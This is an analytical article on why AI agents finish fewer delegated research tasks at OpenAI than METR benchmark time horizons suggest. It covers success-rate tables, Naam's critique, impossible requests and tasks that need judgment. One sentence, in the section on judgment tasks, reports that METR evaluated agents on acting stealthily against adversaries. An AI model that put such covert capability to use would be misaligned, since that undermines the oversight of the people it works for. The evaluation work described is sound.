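People who delegate real work to agents get less from them than benchmark results would suggest. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Around then, the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. Real requests are messier than benchmark tasks, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The rest may come from requests that no agent could have fulfilled, and from different ways of estimating how long a task takes a person.

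### How a job differs from a benchmark task

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why this week's training run is slower than last week's. To turn this request into a benchmark task, someone would have to copy the code and data into a container, write down what the researcher knows about the two runs, specify where the agent should put its answer, and write a test to check it. The researcher's request might be one sentence long. The cause might be a setting that a colleague changed and mentioned only in a team chat, and the researcher might decide partway through the work that the slowdown doesn't matter.

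A benchmark writer who adds details to make a task fair and repeatable also does part of the job. The agent rarely has to work out what the question means, whom to ask or what would count as an answer, which someone has to do in delegated work.

METR acknowledges that its own tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no algorithm can score.

Some critics think this makes the time horizon a poor guide to AI progress. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough to justify its influence. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's benchmark, like most others, uses tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A month-long task with all three properties would still be unlike much of what people do at work.

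Real work can also take a long time to check, whereas a benchmark's verifier usually has to return a result within minutes. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day and made more fixes later in the month.

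### Delegated research at OpenAI

The best public data on delegated work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on November 18. It estimates how often agents finished tasks for OpenAI's researchers without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Most of these requests have no test script, so OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains the basic approach. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome from the success rates. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its rates may not be comparable with September's.

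Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate a lot. Suppose 100 tasks include 37 clear successes, 43 clear failures and 20 that nobody can classify. The reported rate would be 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The excluded tasks are also likely to be hard to check, and benchmarks leave out such tasks too.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). An average over all research is therefore a poor guide to whether to delegate a particular job.

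*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the lower figure as a 75% failure rate, but a task that needs one correction from a researcher hasn't necessarily failed. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, so over 70% of the tasks would have succeeded in the end. The higher figure is more useful to someone who checks on the agent occasionally, and the lower one to someone who leaves it running overnight.

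The rise since March may reflect a change in what researchers delegated rather than an improvement in the agents. A hypothetical team that delegates only monitoring and inference code, with the success rates above, would have an overall success rate of 52% if half its requests were for monitoring. With the same agents, the rate would be 65.5% if three quarters were for monitoring.

A change in delegation could also hide progress. In September, OpenAI said its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents must have improved by more than the table shows. OpenAI's caveat therefore means that the true improvement could be larger or smaller than the table shows, although a change in delegation alone seems unlikely to explain a doubling in seven months.

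Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. As of August, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text the agents produced, so OpenAI's success rates mostly measure performance on work that people had already decided was worth doing.

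### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR horizons. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's implied. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times as long as either company's data implied.

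Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. A researcher at OpenAI could therefore expect an agent to succeed four times out of five only on requests that would take a person about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates support a figure of about this size. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two October rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rates because it lies far below the range of the data. If agents had finished 48% of the shorter tasks instead of 46%, it would have been 26 minutes.

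Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The two-point fit also shows a slow rise, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same period, doubling about every five months, compared with the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. Agents at OpenAI may therefore be getting better at long tasks almost as fast as the benchmarks suggest, while still failing too many short ones.

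### Replies to Naam

According to Naam, critics object that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

The objection about impossible tasks matters most. Benchmark authors usually check that each task is solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to make an idea work that can't. If a share *q* of the requests is impossible, then:

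observed success rate = (1 − *q*) × success rate on possible tasks

Even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of requests if a fifth of them were impossible. If the share were any higher, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length. The table shows the two-point fit corrected for different values of *q*, the share of impossible requests, assuming that *q* is the same in both bands and both months.

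| Share of impossible requests | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes |

If a fifth of the requests were impossible, the October horizon would be 2.7 times as long, which would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to about 12. The horizon would also have more than doubled since March, so the slow growth at 80% could largely be due to impossible requests. But even if 30% of the requests were impossible, the benchmark horizon would still be about seven times the internal one.

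Another possible explanation is that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR mostly times contractors who are new to a project, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, a task that OpenAI counts as one hour might count as five or more for METR. Together with a moderate share of impossible requests, this could account for most or all of the 33-fold ratio. However, neither correction comes from OpenAI's data, so this explanation is only a possibility. ErnestScribbler found that ordinary errors in METR's human times could shift horizons by a factor of about 2.3, which is too small to explain the ratio.

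Replacing the ECI probably wouldn't help much. Naam's figures imply a converted 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, if the 12-minute figure applies to that comparison too. In METR's original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. That is no closer to OpenAI's internal data than the converted figure. The 26.7-hour estimate for September is more doubtful, because at the same ratio it would correspond to a 50% horizon of over 100 hours.

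A lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain the gap at OpenAI either, because Naam's main comparison matches each company's data with benchmark estimates for the same models. Anthropic's models might do better on delegated work, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% is based partly on Claude's own ratings, and it isn't a success rate, because leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

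Outside evaluators have seen more of Anthropic's data but can't share much of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

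METR accepts part of Naam's argument in its explanation of time horizons, where it says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Naam's criticism therefore applies best to forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of real jobs, such as the prediction that by next year agents will do work that takes people years. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly.

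### Tasks that need judgment

Companies train agents largely on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, so agents may be weaker at work that requires judgment. METR (2026) reported this pattern in a June summary of its review of agents inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as in finding security holes or making a program faster, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker when they had to make strategic judgments, act stealthily or predict what an adversary would do.

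In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested agents on parts of AI research that need judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Press accounts differ on this point, so it is safer to conclude only that the models are weaker at judgment than at coding.

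Designing an evaluation is a good test of a model because a design can look complete and still be useless. A model might write clear instructions, a working container and a correct test script for a task that every agent already passes. A program could confirm that the parts run, but someone with experience has to decide whether researchers would learn anything new from the results.

In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a narrower skill, since the model only has to judge an existing argument. But a researcher needs a similar skill to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and an agent without it might pursue a weak idea for days.

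Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. Unlike automatically graded tests, these require METR's staff to read every design, and the results depend partly on their opinion of what is useful.

### Watching one project closely

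In an open-ended project, the agent has to decide what counts as success. For example, if it's asked whether a new training method helps, it might measure only how well the model fits the data it was trained on. Its conclusion could then be wrong even if every program ran correctly.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it focused on poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The software tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, but METR still judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

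METR now has a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. In September, METR (2026) used it to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, along with a test of conceptual reasoning and a limited version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. These tests only supplemented the main evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. METR had access to the model for ten business days, which left little time to run long projects and read the results closely.

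Evaluators who study a single project learn more about why an agent fails, but they can't tell how often it would fail that way. Suppose one agent succeeds on 40% of projects and another on 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 94 projects per agent. If a reviewer needs a day to read each project, reviewing one agent's work would take over four months, and its developer may have released a successor by then.

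A tester could make part of a project repeatable by saving a copy of the machine and the agent's context just before an important decision. Suppose an agent chose a poor measure of success, and the tester reruns it 20 times from just before that choice. If it chooses a poor measure in 18 runs, it tends to make this mistake, whereas two poor choices would suggest that the original run was unlucky. This uses far fewer resources than running 20 full projects, but it tests only one decision. It is also hard to compare two agents this way, because a different agent might have organized the project differently and never faced the same choice.
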